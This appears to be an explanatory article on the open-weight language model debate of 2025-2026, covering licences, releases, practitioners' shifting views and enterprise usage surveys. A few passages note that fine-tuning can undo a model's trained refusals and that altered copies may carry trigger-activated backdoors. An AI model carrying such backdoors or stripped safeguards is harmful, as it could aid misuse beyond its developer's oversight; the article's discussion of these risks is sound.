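# The 2025 debate over open-weight language models: their value to builders and the risks of releasing them

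## What an open-weight model is and how the dispute began

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. ChatGPT and Claude, two of the best-known chatbots, run on closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service or a partner's. In 2025 a series of releases, most of them Chinese, narrowed the gap between open-weight and closed models enough that software builders, investors and safety researchers began to argue seriously about them. Some practitioners thought the models were overhyped, while others had built products on them and listed the benefits. Safety researchers pointed out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are released.

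### What a download hands over

A language model is a very long calculation. The software cuts text into tokens, which are often parts of words and are also the units by which companies count and bill use. It turns each token into numbers, then multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers to produce a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They begin as random values, and the training program repeatedly nudges them to improve the predictions. The weights hold what the model has learned, from French grammar to a habit of refusing certain requests. The software that does the multiplying is generic, and free programs such as vLLM and SGLang can run many different open models.

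According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, anyone who has the file can run the model on their own or rented computers and study the intermediate numbers it produces as it works. They can also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on new data to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning costs very little compared with training a model from scratch. With LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, it takes hours on a single high-end graphics chip (AI Central, *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*).

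Anyone who modifies an open-weight model can share the new version if the licence allows it, and many people do. Hugging Face, the main site for publishing weights, held more than 3 million public models by December 2026, and developers had built over 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). People who download an altered copy risk getting one with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted to appear only when a chosen trigger is present.

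A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up control over how it is used. When Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned and reported the accounts. It could do so partly because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it on their own hardware. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it. It also cannot take the model back. Hugging Face or GitHub can remove the copies they host, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that a determined person can still get a copy from anyone who has saved or re-hosted one.

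Much of the safety argument concerns what happens to safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and put filters on the service that runs it. The filters stay on the developer's servers when it releases the weights, and fine-tuning can undo the refusals. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that some companies control how you deal with the helper they offer, while an open-weight model is a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

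### Degrees of openness

In 2025 people often called all these models "open source", and many still do. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves the term for AI systems released with their parameters, their code, and the information about training data needed to study and modify them. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) compares an open-source system to a cookbook and an open-weight model to a frozen dinner, because both let you eat but only the cookbook lets you cook. Someone with only the weights can adapt a model very well but cannot find out what texts it was trained on, check those texts for bias or copyright trouble, or reproduce the training. Experts still disagree about which components a developer must publish to call a model open source, and whether the term allows any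 restriction on use.

What a developer publishes is one matter and what its licence permits is another, and the two vary independently.

| What anyone can download | Terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and training code | Open source | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |
| Weights, training data and training code | Some restrictions on use | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights | Permissive: Apache 2.0, a standard software licence | gpt-oss (OpenAI) |
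| Weights | Free for most, with conditions on large firms | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
| Weights and the code to run them, without training code | The developer's own restrictive licence | Llama 4 (Meta) |
| Nothing | Terms of service | Claude (Anthropic) |

Developers can also change their licence terms between releases. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under what it called a modified MIT licence. The MIT licence is short and permissive, and programmers have used it for decades. Moonshot added the condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the name "Kimi K2". The programmer Simon Willison compared this clause with the terms of K3, released in July 2026, and found that Moonshot had dropped the MIT name and added a stricter condition (Willison, 2026). A company that sells "model as a service"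 must now reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have together taken in more than $20 million over twelve months.

That phrase covers businesses that give others access to a model in a way that lets them control its inputs, parameters or training data, The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reported. It excludes companies that only build the model into a feature of their own product. A large retailer with a K3 shopping assistant therefore has to credit Moonshot with a label at most, whereas a big cloud company that sells K3 itself, in competition with Moonshot's own service, has to negotiate with Moonshot. Moonshot kept both conditions for K3.1 Pro in November 2026, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A month later, Amazon used the same sum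 in the licence of its Ergo model, which restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue.

Other developers moved both toward and away from open weights. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software analyst firm RedMonk, describes Meta's move from the open-weight Llama to the closed Muse Spark. Alibaba published a 27-billion-parameter version of its once-closed Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 and put the far larger version under commercial restrictions. These licences may not all be enforceable, because the usual open-source licences depend on copyright and courts have not settled whether copyright applies to weights.

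### Three ways of using a model

Most people use AI as a closed service. They pay a subscription or a price per token, the model runs on the developer's or a partner's machines, and the developer sets the price and decides how long the model stays available. AI Central noted that when Anthropic retired two Claude models in 2026, every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working.

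People can use an open-weight model without running it on their own hardware. Inference providers are companies that run models, often open-weight ones, and sell access by the token. For the customer, this is much like using a closed service, except that several companies sell the same model. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many companies. Willison saw that most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A customer whose provider raises prices or drops the model can usually get the same model elsewhere. However, the customer's data still goes to someone else's computers, and the provider can log and filter requests.

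Self-hosting means running the model on hardware that the user owns or rents. The data can then stay inside the organisation, no supplier can retire the model, and no outsider sees what users ask it. Both sides of the dispute cite these features, because they may appeal to a hospital and also to someone planning a cyberattack.

Customers can use Amazon's Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for models, or download the weights and run it themselves, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Amazon reportedly charges Bedrock customers $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and will cover them against intellectual-property claims over what the model produces.

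Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its size determines who can run it themselves. A weight stored at the common precision of 16 bits takes up two bytes, so K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot published them in a compressed form that takes up 1.56 terabytes, still far too much for any home computer. Like most of the largest models, K3 is a "mixture of experts", in which only a small part of the network processes each token. This reduces the computing per token, but the machine must keep all the weights available because the next token may need a different part. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model takes 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 14 at four bits, and the four-bit version fits on a good consumer graphics card.

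### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

Developers have long published model weights, and people have argued about whether this is safe for nearly as long as modern language models have existed. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-1 in 2018. The next year it held back GPT-2, saying among other things that people might use it to flood the internet with spam, but released it nine months later. It kept GPT-3 closed in 2020. As the commercial value of the models became clear, more American developers kept their weights closed too. Meta was the main exception, and until 2025 its Llama models were the most prominent open-weight models.

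DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese company, released the weights of a strong model around Christmas 2024. In January 2025 it followed with R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had announced its first model of this kind, o1, only four months earlier. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* recalls that DeepSeek's app briefly passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store and that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by almost 20%. The fall temporarily took more than half a trillion dollars off Nvidia's value. Investors had assumed that leading AI would stay scarce and expensive, and R1, which was free to download, appeared to undercut both assumptions.

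Meta responded in April with Llama 4, but it never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest model of that generation. Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, in July, and The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* compared the release to DeepSeek's. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after testing how dangerous it could make them by fine-tuning. By December 2025, Understanding AI judged Qwen the leading open family and none of the American releases as good as the best Chinese ones. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, was skeptical of releasing open weights. "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," he told analysts that month, according to RedMonk.

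Releases in 2026 were larger and came faster. In a single week of April, Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek each released a model. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked them as the world's three leading open-weight models in *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17. Three days later it stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It published the weights on July 27. Such a delay between launch and the release of weights has become normal. RedMonk puts it at 10 to 14 days for Chinese developers and often a hundred or more for American ones, when they publish the weights at all.

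K3 turned a commercial and technical argument into a diplomatic one. Anthropic and American officials accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which means training K3 on that model's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models, as Google does with Gemini to make its small Gemma models, but most forbid competitors from doing so. Before the end of July, the White House had raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models.

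Chinese developers still led in December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, first among open-weight models. It ranked Amazon's Ergo, which came out on December 1, a year after Garman's remark, first among the American ones. In late November, before Ergo came out, the top four models in Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* were all Chinese: K3.1 Pro, then models from Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The highest American entry, from the start-up Thinking Machines, was fifth, and the French company Mistral was eighth. Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek models also hold most of the top places for popularity on Hugging Face.

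### Four questions under one name

People who disagreed about open models in these two years were often answering different questions. For example, the usage share, the part of all use that goes to open-weight models, depends on whether one counts firms, workloads, tokens or dollars. A company that sends a billion tokens a day to a cheap open model and uses Anthropic's closed models for its hardest work would be an open-model user by tokens, even though most of its spending could well go to Anthropic.

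A model can be useful without being the best, though being popular doesn't make it useful. One that sorts invoices cheaply inside a company's own network may be worth having even if a closed model would beat it at every task. RedMonk argues that buyers care about whether a model passes a threshold of usefulness. In its view, closed models became far more useful in November 2025, and the important date is when open models reached that same level, even if they never match the newest closed ones.

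Whether open models are as good as closed ones depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model reaching it. A lag of a few months may not matter to the firm with the invoices but may matter a great deal to one that sells a coding assistant. The answer also depends on the test and on whether one counts the closed models that laboratories haven't released.

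Another question is whether releasing the weights is safe. Researchers often put it in terms of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. A weak model is safe to release largely because it is weak, so the progress that strengthens the builders' case also makes the safety objections harder to answer. Each release also raises the baseline against which the next one is judged, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

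## Why some practitioners called open models overhyped

Most of the sceptics in 2025 built AI products or invested in companies that did. The figure they repeated most was that open models had 5% of enterprise use "and going down". Shawn Wang, known as swyx, said this in March 2025 on a joint episode of Latent Space, the podcast he co-hosts for software engineers who work with AI, and Unsupervised Learning, a podcast by venture investors. He was recalling what an earlier guest had said. That guest was Ankur Goyal, founder of Braintrust, whose software helps developers test AI products and log what they do. Goyal's original statement was narrower, and he had described a decline in something else.

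### How "less than 5%" became a falling market share

Goyal gave that interview, Latent Space's *Production AI Engineering starts with Evals*, in September 2024. Near the end, swyx referred to the decline of open source in production, and Goyal corrected him: "Decline of fine-tuning in production." swyx then asked for a number, suggesting 5% or 10% of the workload. After confirming that the question was now about open-source models, Goyal said he had no exact figure because of how Braintrust is deployed, but that among customers running in production, "it's less than 5%".

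The hosts wrote in their show notes that adoption of open models was under 5% "and DECLINING", but Goyal never said in the two-hour conversation that the use of open models was falling. He said that very few of his customers were fine-tuning models, and that more of them had been running fine-tuned models six months before. The hosts merged this with his statement about open models, which came about 15 minutes later. By March 2025 swyx was applying the figure to enterprises in general. He repeated it in April 2026, still crediting Goyal, but by then he was calling it open source's market share.

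The two trends are separate, though easy to confuse because fine-tuning is one of the main reasons to want a model's weights. A company can run an open model without altering it, and OpenAI was at that time letting customers fine-tune its closed models almost for free. Goyal's reasons for the decline in fine-tuning had little to do with openness. He said that a carefully written prompt with a few worked examples often did as well or better, without the risk of damaging the model's general abilities, and that a better general model might later make the work unnecessary. In March 2025, swyx told a similar story about Bloomberg, which had trained its own finance model, concluded that closed models were better, and stopped. He said Bloomberg kept the data pipeline and the team.

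Even "less than 5%" is hard to interpret. Goyal may have meant that less than 5% of his customers used open models, or that open models did less than 5% of the customers' work. He probably couldn't have measured either precisely, because some customers, including Zapier and Airtable, had insisted on keeping their data in their own cloud accounts. His customers were also an unusual group. *Investing in Braintrust* (Casado, 2024) lists Notion, Stripe, Vercel, Airtable, Instacart and Zapier among them, all American software and internet companies that care enough about the quality of their AI features to pay for testing tools. Their choices are weak evidence of what a hospital or a bank would use, and no evidence of what hobbyists run at home.

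Goyal said that OpenAI had close to 100% of his customers' use until Anthropic released Claude 3 in the spring of 2024, and that an overwhelming majority still used it in September. Because every other developer, open or closed, was competing for the remainder, open models' share of under 5% is weak evidence that customers had considered and rejected them.

The 5% usage share also depends on what is counted. *What 375 AI Builders Actually Ship* (Tunguz, 2025) reported a survey in which 70% of teams used open models in some capacity, which could mean running one small model for one small job. In AI + a16z's *Evals, Feedback Loops, and the Engineering That Makes AI Work* (February 2026), Goyal said that few of his customers used Chinese models, but that those models processed a very large share of his customers' tokens and accounted for little of their spending. He was talking about Chinese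 models rather than all open ones, so his answer doesn't directly update the 5%.

Goyal had no obvious reason to disparage open models. Braintrust's investors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, which publishes many of its models' weights, according to FinSMEs' *Braintrust Raises $36M in Series A Funding*. Greylock, another investor, also listed Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as an investor. If anything, Braintrust benefits when customers have many models to choose from, because it sells tools for comparing them. But the February 2026 conversation was friendly, and its host, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had led the firm's investment in Braintrust.

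### Companies still looking for a use

When swyx cited the 5%, the investor Jacob Effron, who hosts Unsupervised Learning, offered an explanation for the low adoption. He said enterprises were still trying to discover what AI could do for them, so they took what they thought was the most powerful model and looked for anything that worked. By the time they found something, a new generation of models had come out and they started searching again.

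Companies have good reason to use the strongest model during a trial. A trial uses few tokens, so a cheaper model saves little, and if a weak model fails, the company can't tell whether the task is beyond AI or only beyond that model. But this argument applies only to the trial stage. It implies that the use of open models should grow once companies know what they want done and begin doing it millions of times, as Effron himself expected.

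In 2026, Goyal told Casado that a few "very shrewd" customers had noticed that some of their high-volume tasks never changed, and had told their staff to ignore the excitement over new releases. Some were still running Llama 3.1, which Meta had released in 2024. One team used it for customer service and knew its quirks so well that it could get the accuracy and speed it needed, so it had no reason to start again with another model.

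Goyal had also tested how close newer open models were to being good enough for a particular job. His test compared two ways for an AI agent to find information, by typing commands into a computer or by querying a database. Anthropic's recent Claude Sonnet models scored 100%. Kimi K2.5 scored about 75% and often got lost, but GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5, two Chinese models released shortly afterwards, both scored 95%, and Goyal thought most of their remaining errors were arguably grading mistakes. GLM-5 cost a third as much as Sonnet, and MiniMax M2.5 a third as much as GLM-5. One test on one kind of task can't rank the models in general, but a company with similar work could have cut its bill by almost nine-tenths by switching from Sonnet to MiniMax M2.5, with a small loss of accuracy.

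Most companies hadn't reached that stage, or at least their attention was elsewhere. Goyal described a cycle in which a closed developer releases a much better model, as OpenAI and Anthropic had with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and everyone stops talking about open models. Open models nearly catch up over roughly three months, and people begin to ask why they are paying for closed ones. Then another closed model usually comes out before many enterprises have switched. If Goyal is right, practitioners' opinions of open models depend a good deal on when they are asked, which is a reason to be careful with any single podcast, including the ones here.

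### Good weights, unreliable hosts

Goyal thought the figure was low in 2024 because people wanted availability. swyx had mentioned two inference providers, Together and Fireworks, as ways to get that availability with open models. Goyal replied that every time he benchmarked such a service, he found a bug and texted the chief executive, who had it fixed. OpenAI, by contrast, he said, had a single endpoint that could handle any amount of work a developer sent.

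Developers had also written their software around OpenAI's conventions. In most of the production systems Goyal saw, the model called tools, meaning it sent structured requests to other programs. Switching to a model that couldn't do this, or that used a different format, meant rewriting code. Goyal thought Anthropic had been shrewd to adopt a format close to OpenAI's, because customers could then switch without undoing their work.

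These problems came from how the models were hosted, not from the weights. Closed models had similar trouble when someone other than their developer ran them. According to Goyal, customers who tried to get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, or Anthropic's through Amazon's, had struggled with capacity and with access to the newest versions. In 2024, OpenAI's own service was more reliable than nearly everyone else's, but any provider with enough money and good engineers could in principle have matched it.

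In February 2026, Goyal still found higher error rates among the companies that served open models, and said that customers had to "beg the CEO" for permission to send more requests. Moonshot had similar trouble months later, when demand for Kimi K3 exceeded its computing capacity. The complaint remained accurate, but it didn't stop Goyal's customers from sending a great many tokens to Chinese models. Companies with a large, steady workload could negotiate with a provider or rent their own graphics chips. For one such workload, Braintrust was getting a rate almost ten times lower than that of GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Poor reliability seems to have deterred customers who wanted something that worked right away much more than those who were willing to spend weeks on saving money.

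### Whether DeepSeek was only a good copy

Jordan Segall, another investor in the March 2025 conversation, called DeepSeek overhyped. He argued that repeating something is always about ten times cheaper than inventing it, and that DeepSeek had repeated others' work very well. He granted that it was a good new entrant among open models but saw nothing fundamentally new in it.

Alessio Fanelli, swyx's co-host, disagreed on one point. He said earlier open models had mostly been slightly worse and cheaper versions of closed ones, whereas R1 was the first to show its written reasoning, or reasoning traces, in full. Six months earlier, in the Goyal interview, swyx had called it ridiculous that OpenAI's newly released o1 charged customers for thousands of tokens of reasoning without showing them the text. Goyal had answered that someone might soon publish an open model of the same kind and give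 developers control over the reasoning, which DeepSeek then did with R1. Developers using R1 could read where the reasoning had gone wrong, and other laboratories could train their own models on the traces.

Shortly before Segall spoke, Effron had said he was surprised at how quickly an open model had caught up. He had wondered whether closed developers would pull further ahead with reasoning models, because each advance might help them make the next. He saw a model company's value as the time during which only that company can build products on its best model, and that time had turned out to be much shorter than he had expected a year earlier.

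Segall and Effron were judging different things. If copying is cheap, DeepSeek deserves less credit as a scientific pioneer, and an investor might doubt that it could stay ahead of the next copier. Neither point matters much to a company choosing a model, because a copy does the same work as the original. If anything, cheap copying is worse news for the closed developers that paid for the invention. Casado made that argument in February 2026, when he said a customer could wait three months for a new ability to appear in someone else's model.

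The argument is stronger as a warning about the future. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that volunteers can write open-source software with little more than their time, but someone has to pay for the expensive hardware and energy needed to train a model. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) argued that if open developers distil closed models, they are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". How much their progress depends on distillation is disputed. To the extent that it does, open models would improve more slowly whenever closed developers slowed down.

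### "There's no team open source"

swyx objected to the way Effron had put it. Open source hadn't caught up, he said; DeepSeek had, and most of the others were distilling from DeepSeek. He expected DeepSeek to stop publishing its weights before long. "There's no team open source," he said, only companies that choose to publish or not, and everyone had been lucky that one of them did. The only other developer he could see that might match the closed laboratories from scratch was Meta, whose Llama 4 he was waiting for.

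He was right that releases depend on a few companies' decisions, but those companies didn't behave as he had guessed. DeepSeek was still publishing weights in 2026, whereas Meta turned to closed models after Llama 4, so anyone who had been counting on Meta's next release would have had to change plans.

Competition made the risk that any one developer would stop publishing open models less serious than it looked in March 2025. Tunguz tracked weekly token volumes on the OpenRouter marketplace and found that by early 2026 MiniMax and Kimi had overtaken DeepSeek, the early leader among open models. Releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek itself then changed the order again. An application that could switch models through such a marketplace didn't need any one of these companies to keep publishing.

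But most of these companies are Chinese, so a policy change by one government could affect many of them at once. Beyang Liu, chief technology officer of the coding-tools company Sourcegraph, described the same dependence in January 2026. Every competitive open coding model his team had tested could be traced to a Chinese laboratory, according to a16z's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026), which added that American companies had gone silent on open models after Llama 3. That was an exaggeration, as OpenAI had released gpt-oss five months earlier, but Liu's tests are still evidence that Chinese open models had become useful and had few competitors. Artzi suspected that Chinese industrial policy was funding part of this work, though he stressed that outsiders can't tell how independent the laboratories are.

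The objection also applies only to future models, since nobody can recall weights that are already public. Goyal's customers could keep using Llama 3.1 for years, whatever Meta did next, and that may be enough for a task that never changes. But a company that needs the newest abilities depends on somebody's willingness to give away the next expensive model.

### Why swyx changed his mind

swyx and Effron recorded another joint episode in April 2026, Latent Space's *AIE Europe Debrief + Agent Labs Thesis* (2026). Effron asked what swyx had changed his mind about in the past year. He named open models first: he had been "kind of bearish", and he now believed that their share was rising. Part of what he was revising was a decline that Goyal had never reported. Even so, the reasons he and Effron gave address the objections of the year before quite directly.

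The first, from Effron, was that companies were moving from finding out what the models could do to doing known tasks at scale, where they cared about cost and speed. swyx said he had seen companies that build AI agents start with the best closed models and adapt them to a field such as programming. Once they have enough work and enough data from their users, they train smaller models of their own for frequent tasks that don't vary much. As evidence that this was more than marketing, he said that users of Cursor's and Cognition's coding tools often picked those companies' own models from a menu, even when the price wasn't subsidised.

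Fine-tuning came back into favour for the same reason. In March 2025 swyx said he couldn't see how companies selling it would become large. A year later he expected the business to work because the supply of open models, on which it depends, had improved. Effron used to think it pointless to train a model for higher quality when a better general model would arrive within months. He now reasoned that a temporary improvement could be worth its price, since application companies threw away other engineering work every three months too. swyx added that a company that discards the trained model still keeps the data, as Bloomberg did.

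Part of swyx's argument about speed rested on new chips that several companies were building as alternatives to Nvidia's graphics processors. These chips could produce thousands of tokens per second instead of fewer than a hundred. He had once doubted that faster output mattered much, but had come to think that every tenfold increase would make new kinds of product possible, and that customers would accept a slightly weaker model at such speeds. This was still mostly a forecast. He could name only two companies that had committed to such chips, Cognition and OpenAI, and OpenAI is a closed developer, so the chips are not limited to open models.

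swyx also changed the population he was talking about. The best fifth of AI companies behaves very differently from the rest, he said, and it was the only group he cared about. That group was "definitely going towards more open models", and Fireworks and Together, the providers whose bugs Goyal had been reporting in 2024, were doing extremely well. If he is right about the split, a typical company could still have been using closed models for everything while the most advanced ones moved the other way, and an industry average would hide the change. Those companies may also be showing what the others will do later, though swyx offered no figures for either group.

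When Effron remarked that the capability gap between closed and open models seemed to be growing, swyx answered that it was hard to tell because developers can easily tune a model to do well on public benchmarks. He had seen people choose open models in large volumes on OpenRouter, but many were heavily discounted, and he thought the totals needed adjusting for price. His testimony is good evidence of why well-informed builders had begun to take open models seriously, but his claim that their share was rising across the market is an impression, as was his earlier belief that it was falling.

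Both impressions came from people with money at stake. Effron, Segall and Fanelli were venture investors, and Fanelli had put money into E2B, which provides a place for agents to run code. By 2026 swyx was working with Cognition, which trains its own models and runs them on one of the new chips. He had also invested in MatX, a start-up designing such chips, and he told listeners that the rising interest in alternatives to Nvidia had been very rewarding for him. He disclosed these ties during the episodes. They don't show that he was wrong, but his revised opinion favoured businesses he was involved in.

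It would be difficult to find a commentator without such ties. Artzi thought self-interest had largely taken over the debate on every side. OpenAI and Anthropic have valuations to protect from free competitors. Nvidia gains if many small developers train models, since none will be strong enough to design their own chips. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. University researchers, including Artzi, support open models because their work depends on them. He also disclosed that he worked for Google DeepMind, and he left Google out of the essay.

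## What surveys of companies found

Surveys published in 2025 and 2026 cover far more companies than any podcast guest's list of customers, but their results range from 11% to 79%, mostly because researchers asked different questions. Some measured adoption by asking whether people used any open model at all. Others estimated how much of companies' AI work was done with open models, or asked executives whether they intended to use more of them. A company can use an open model, plan to use more, and still do nearly all its AI work on closed ones.

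### One company, three answers

Alder Mutual, a hypothetical insurer, sends a million requests a month to AI models. An open model sorts the incoming mail, using 100,000 requests at a tenth of a cent each. Closed models handle the other 900,000, mostly letters and customers' questions, at one cent each. The head of technology plans to move a second task to an open model.

A survey of adoption would count Alder as a user of both open and closed models, which is why the two percentages in such a survey can add up to well over 100. A survey of workload share would record 10% for open models. Measured by spending, their share would be about 1%, because Alder pays $100 a month for the open model and $9,000 for the closed ones. If asked about intentions, the head of technology would say that Alder expects to use open models more.

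Suppose she carries out the plan, but in the same year Alder's programmers take up a coding assistant that runs on a closed model.

| Alder Mutual | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly requests to open models | 100,000 | 240,000 |
| Monthly requests to closed models | 900,000 | 2,760,000 |
| Uses an open model | Yes | Yes |
| Open share of requests | 10% | 8% |
| Open share of spending | About 1% | About 1% |

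Alder has more than doubled its use of open models, as planned, but their share of its work has fallen, so a newspaper could accurately report either a rise or a decline.

### Most organisations use an open model somewhere

Surveys report high figures for the adoption of open-source AI. McKinsey and two charities, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries for *Open source in the age of AI*, published in early 2025. Of the respondents' organisations, 63% used an open-source AI model, and in the technology industry 72% did. In several layers of the software and data beneath an AI product, more than half used open-source technology, often alongside products from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. This result covers tools as well as models, so a company could count towards it without running an open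 model.

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a survey that the research firm ran in May 2026 with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It covered 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Open-model use was highest in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, at 89% each, so a survey of only American developers would probably have given a lower figure.

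Many of these developers were still experimenting. Only 51% of those who used open models ran them in production, meaning in a finished system that does real work, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Multiplying these shares by the adoption rates gives about 40% of all the developers with an open model in production and about 45% with a closed one. Open models therefore led by eight points in adoption but trailed by about four points in production.

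The gap between closed and open models in reaching production was widest at large companies. Among professional developers at businesses with 2 to 50 employees, 54% of those using closed models and 53% of those using open ones had reached production. At companies with more than 1,000 employees, the shares were 73% and 57%. SlashData argued that money and expertise can't be the main obstacle, since large companies have more of both. That is plausible, but large companies also tend to have stricter security and legal reviews, which could cancel out the advantage. In McKinsey's survey, 56% of respondents cited security and compliance as a barrier to open-source AI, more than cited any other barrier.

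### Closed models did most of the work in 2025

The low figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. It surveyed 150 technical decision-makers between June 30 and July 10, 2025, and estimated that 13% of AI workloads ran on open models, down from 19% six months earlier (Menlo Ventures, 2025). Respondents reported what share of their workloads used each model, and the firm gave more weight to those whose companies used AI on a larger scale. In November it surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at American enterprises. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) used their answers to estimate the open share at 11%. Both estimates are more than double Goyal's "less than 5%", though he was describing only his own customers.

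Menlo changed both the respondents and the measure between surveys, so the apparent steady decline in its figures may partly reflect those changes. Keenable's *There is no single open-vs-proprietary share*, an automatically compiled table of published statistics, gives the samples for the two earlier surveys.

| Published | Respondents | What the share measured | Open share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Over 450 executives in the US and Europe | Models in production | Under 15% |
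| November 2024 | 600 American IT decision-makers at firms with 50 or more employees | Enterprise usage | 19% |
| July 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers at firms with 5,000 or more employees and at venture-backed start-ups | Production workloads | 13% |
| December 2025 | 495 American enterprise decision-makers | Estimated dollars | 11% |

The drop from 19% to 13% may be mostly chance. If each respondent had used only open or only closed models, sampling error could have moved the July figure by about five points either way and the earlier one by about three. Companies split their work between open and closed models, which makes the average less variable, but weighting by scale makes it more variable because a few large users then heavily affect the result. The fall from 19% to 11% is harder to attribute to chance because the last sample was much bigger.

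The switch to dollars could explain some of that fall. Open models are generally cheaper, so the same amount of work accounts for a smaller share of spending, as it does at Alder. Tully and colleagues started from the workloads that respondents reported and adjusted them using the companies' scale and published financial results, but they don't explain how they allowed for price differences. They also call the same market shares both "spend" and "usage" in one paragraph. Their estimate of the total market leaves out companies that serve models, such as Fireworks, where many users of open models spend their money. If they left those companies out of the shares too, 11% is too low.

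Open models probably did lose some share, and Tully and colleagues attribute the loss partly to Meta, which had released no major new Llama model since April. Llama made up 9 of open models' 13 percentage points in July, so one disappointing model family could lower the total. DeepSeek had 1% in July despite its publicity in January, and all Chinese open models together had 1% in November.

Menlo doesn't seem to have published a figure for 2026. Keenable, which searched for statistics published up to September 4, doesn't list one, and Menlo's last two annual reports came out in late November and December. The 11% figure is therefore a year old, and the survey behind it predates all the strong Chinese releases of 2026.

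### What executives planned and preferred

In McKinsey's survey, 76% of respondents expected their organisations to use more open-source AI over the next several years. Menlo's estimates of open models' share then fell, but the respondents may still have been right because total spending grew. Menlo estimates that companies spent $3.5 billion on access to models in 2024 and $12.5 billion in 2025. If its shares are shares of spending, spending on open models doubled from about $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion.

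The consultancy Capgemini asked a similar question in September 2026, in a survey of 500 executives in 10 countries at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. News reports in November said that nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use open-weight models more over the next year. But Capgemini put this question to only 259 of the executives, as EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026) pointed out, so the 58% who expected more use were about 150 people. Their jobs covered AI costs, strategy, technology or purchasing, so they were probably better informed than the average executive, and perhaps more concerned about costs. An executive who expected open models to go from 1% of the work to 2% would have given the same answer as one who planned to replace closed models entirely.

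A year earlier, Capgemini had surveyed 1,607 executives at companies of similar size. Many preferred commercial products for their support and security, according to Computer Weekly's *Execs shy away from open models and open source AI*. The two surveys' findings are compatible, because an executive can prefer closed products and still plan to buy fewer of them when money is short.

Andreessen Horowitz, whose partner Martin Casado interviewed Goyal, also surveyed companies about their preferences. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the answers of 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Over a third preferred closed models, and that preference had risen steadily since the firm's first such survey in March 2024. Still, up to two-thirds of the executives did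 not express a preference for closed models.

### Why respondents stayed with closed models

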